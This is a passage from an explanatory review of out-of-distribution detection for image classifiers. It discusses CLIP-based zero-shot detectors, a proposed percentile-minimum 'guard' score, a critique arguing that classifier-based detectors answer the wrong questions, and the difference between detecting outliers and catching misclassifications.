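The same kind of expansion gives the energy of the similarities:

energy(x) ≈ log K + mean ℓ + (variance of ℓ)/2

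The variance term is tiny for such similar numbers, so energy here nearly equals the image's average similarity to all the class names. On ImageNet, that average covers 1,000 different classes, which explains how energy can accept 97% of the outliers.

The distinction between the strength and the sharpness of a match accounts for much of the table. A satellite image does not match any class name sharply, so sharpness carries almost no information on EuroSAT, and MCM fails. On CUB-200, bird photographs match the bird names more strongly than most outliers do, so maximum logit accepts only 2% of the outliers, while MCM, which ignores the overall strength of the match, accepts 23%. ImageNet has 1,000 class names, so an outlier can match one fairly well by chance, and sharpness works better. When De la Jara's team ran the test with random subsets of ImageNet's classes, maximum logit fell further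 behind MCM as the number of classes grew, so the label list alone can change which detector looks better.

How well NegLabel works depends on what its vocabulary, WordNet, covers. Between 89.5% and 93.0% of the words it chose for other datasets were also chosen for ImageNet. WordNet describes ImageNet's usual outliers well because ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, but it helps much less in telling handwritten digits from letters or clothes.

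This explains the scores convincingly, but it is hard to use in advance. De la Jara and colleagues class a dataset as one where level works because level-based detectors did well on it. An operator without outliers can check whether the ID images match their class names sharply, and would notice the trouble with EuroSAT, but can't tell whether the outliers will differ in level or in sharpness.

### A score that keeps both

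Their remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, adds level and sharpness to an existing detector. It converts each of the three scores into a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID images and takes the lowest:

guard(x) = min(percentile of the detector's score, percentile of level, percentile of sharpness)

Suppose an image is at the 60th percentile for MCM, the 70th for sharpness, and the 1st for level. The guard's score for it is 1, so the guard most likely flags it. Averaging the three percentiles would give about 44 and let the image through.

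Taking the minimum requires a lower threshold on each score. If the three scores were independent, accepting 95% of ID images would require a cut at about the 1.7th percentile of each, instead of the 5th percentile of one. A score that carries no information still uses up some of the 5% of ID images that can be rejected. De la Jara's team tested this by replacing level and sharpness with random noise, which raised MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 54.1%. Using the real level and sharpness lowered it to 30.5%, so the gain comes from the information in those two measurements.

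This average covers five tasks, with ImageNet (two versions), CIFAR (two datasets) and MNIST weighted equally. The guard improved the average for all nine detectors that the team wrapped in it. NegLabel fell from 56.4% to 29.2%, and the gap between the best and worst of the five detectors that need no word list or fitted distances shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3. The choice of detector matters less with the guard, but detection on ImageNet-1K is still not good. MCM accepted 53.9% of the outliers there with the guard, compared with 60.0% without it.

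The main weakness of this evidence is that the team developed the guard on smaller samples of the same five tasks. They then froze its settings and applied it to SigLIP2 and PE-Core, which is a better test. MCM's average improved on both, by 14.3 and 8.6 points, but 5 of the 15 results across the three models got worse. Maximum logit's average on SigLIP2 also got worse. In a later extension to nine versions of the three models, the guard worsened 55 of 135 results, one by 16 points.

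A milder version moves the detector's percentile only a third of the way towards the guard's. It improved 110 of the 135 results and made none worse by more than about a point, but its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full guard. De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the one-third weight after seeing where the full guard had failed. The audit and the remedy come from a single preprint, and the remedy in particular needs testing by another group on datasets not used to design it.

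### The argument that detectors answer the wrong questions

If rankings change because each score relies on different evidence, better evidence might solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that no score taken from an ordinary classifier can do so. The argument has four premises:

1. A classifier learns features that tell its own classes apart, and it has no reason to learn those that tell its classes from everything else.
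2. A detector based on features measures how far an input lies from the training features. That is not the same as whether it comes from another distribution.
3. A detector based on logits measures how unsure the classifier is about the label. That is not the same either.
4. Combining the scores, enlarging the model or training on outliers does not remove the mismatch.

For the first premise, the researchers trained a network on only three of CIFAR-10's classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. The training task had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

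They also estimated how much of this error no feature-based detector could avoid. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of the outliers in *ImageNet-OOD*, the cleaned set of new classes. This "oracle" could not separate the two groups cleanly, even though it was trained on labelled outliers, which a real detector never sees. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a method such as KNN might use differences that the linear classifier misses.

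The second premise concerns directions in the feature space. The researchers kept between 32 and 256 of the main directions of variation, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best score on a given outlier set. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for *ImageNet-OOD* made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relevant directions depend on the outliers, but an operator has only ID data to choose them with. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that SVHN stands out in directions the classifier barely uses.

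Classifiers can be unsure about ID images and confident about outliers. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a cup, so more than one label is correct and classifiers are rightly unsure. When only such pictures were used as ID data, the AUROC against *ImageNet-OOD* was only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of stripes from the Textures set as about ImageNet's own images, and detectors based on logits did no better than chance on the stripes. Across 14 models and three outlier sets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers at the usual threshold.

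The paper extends the point to text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. MSP accepted 95.6% of the sentence pairs from one new source and 82.6% from another. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because that source uses the same task with sentences from image captions. BART may be confident on these pairs because it classifies them correctly, and on the usual view of covariate shift, a detector should accept such pairs.

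### Whether the usual remedies help

The fourth premise is the most important one for practice, since most recent work tries one of these remedies.

The researchers added a normalised Mahalanobis score to MSP. The sum helped some models on Textures but gave no clear gain on iNaturalist or *ImageNet-OOD*. ViM did not consistently beat the scores it combines either. This conflicts only mildly with ViM's success on plankton and medical images, because the claim is only that combining scores does not help reliably. The ImageNet results above support this claim.

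Detection improved steadily with larger models trained on more data. MSP's FPR95 on *ImageNet-OOD* fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data. Even with that model, the oracle lost more than 5% to overlapping features, and the best practical detector stayed well below the oracle.

Outlier exposure improved detection for most of the outlier sets with new classes, though not for MNIST. But it reduced classification accuracy, which detection scores don't measure, on pictures of known classes with a changed look. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for example, a classifier trained with outlier exposure was more than 10% less accurate than an ordinary one. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures also makes it unsure about familiar things that look unusual.

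A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to put outliers in an extra class, using cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Some detectors measure uncertainty about the model by training several networks and flagging inputs on which they disagree. Disagreement shrinks as training data increase, because more data leave fewer plausible models. In a small example with three classes, detection got worse as ID data increased. With unlimited data the disagreement would vanish, though outliers would still exist.

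The argument also applies to generative models, although their failures have other causes. These models estimate p(x), but the probability that x is an outlier also depends on how likely x is under the outlier distribution.

### Useful for a stated task

That last point is also the basis for the best reply to the argument. Nobody can compute the probability that an input is an outlier without assuming something about the outliers, so no detector can meet the argument's standard. Fang and colleagues had proved a version of this in 2022. The argument is strong against claims to have a general detector, but it does not show that a score is useless once an operator has said which outliers matter and how serious a mistake would be.

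In the plankton benchmark, for example, a marine station wants to discard bubbles and particles, and it has plenty of both. ViM catches 86% of them while keeping 95% of the target species. As long as the next batch of bubbles looks like the last, the station doesn't need ViM to estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* partly agrees. It leaves the meaning of OOD to the user, calls extensive pre-training useful, and says an extra class can work when its examples represent future outliers.

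Operators may also want to stop the classifier's wrong answers, which is a different task. Uncertainty about the label is close to the right thing to measure for it.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are ID images and 100 come from a new camera. It misclassifies 90 of the ID images and 20 of the new ones. A perfect OOD detector flags all 100 new images, which stops 20 errors but discards 80 correct answers. Of the 900 answers that remain, 10% are wrong. A second detector also flags 100 inputs, and the classifier got 60 of them wrong, whether they were ID images or new ones. This leaves 50 errors among 900 answers, or 5.6%, yet the second detector would score poorly in every benchmark described above.

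In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues observed that research on OOD detection, misclassification prediction and model uncertainty claims to serve the same purpose but uses separate tests. They compared the methods on how well their scores catch a classifier's failures under several kinds of shift, and the plain softmax baseline did best overall. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues studied monitors that discard unsafe predictions while a system runs. They found that very good OOD scores can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection does not identify the one that catches the most errors.

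In the zero-shot audit, CLIP labels only 38.4% of MNIST's digits correctly from the class names. With the guard, MCM accepts 16.0% of MNIST's outliers, down from 30.8%, but most of the digits it accepts still get the wrong label. De la Jara and colleagues note that better rejection alone does not make such a classifier ready for use.

Testing for errors depends on the classifier, because a different classifier makes different errors and so changes which inputs the detector should flag. A score from one study is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform with another network. Testing for errors also can't replace OOD detection for new classes, where the two aims coincide because the classifier is always wrong.

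On medical images, feature-based detectors were clearly better at flagging a change of scanner or tissue. But Gutbrod and colleagues scored them on whether the image had changed, not on whether the diagnosis was wrong, so we can't tell from these results whether the detectors would prevent more errors. If a classifier reads scans from a new scanner correctly, a detector that flags them all takes up hospital staff's time and prevents no errors.
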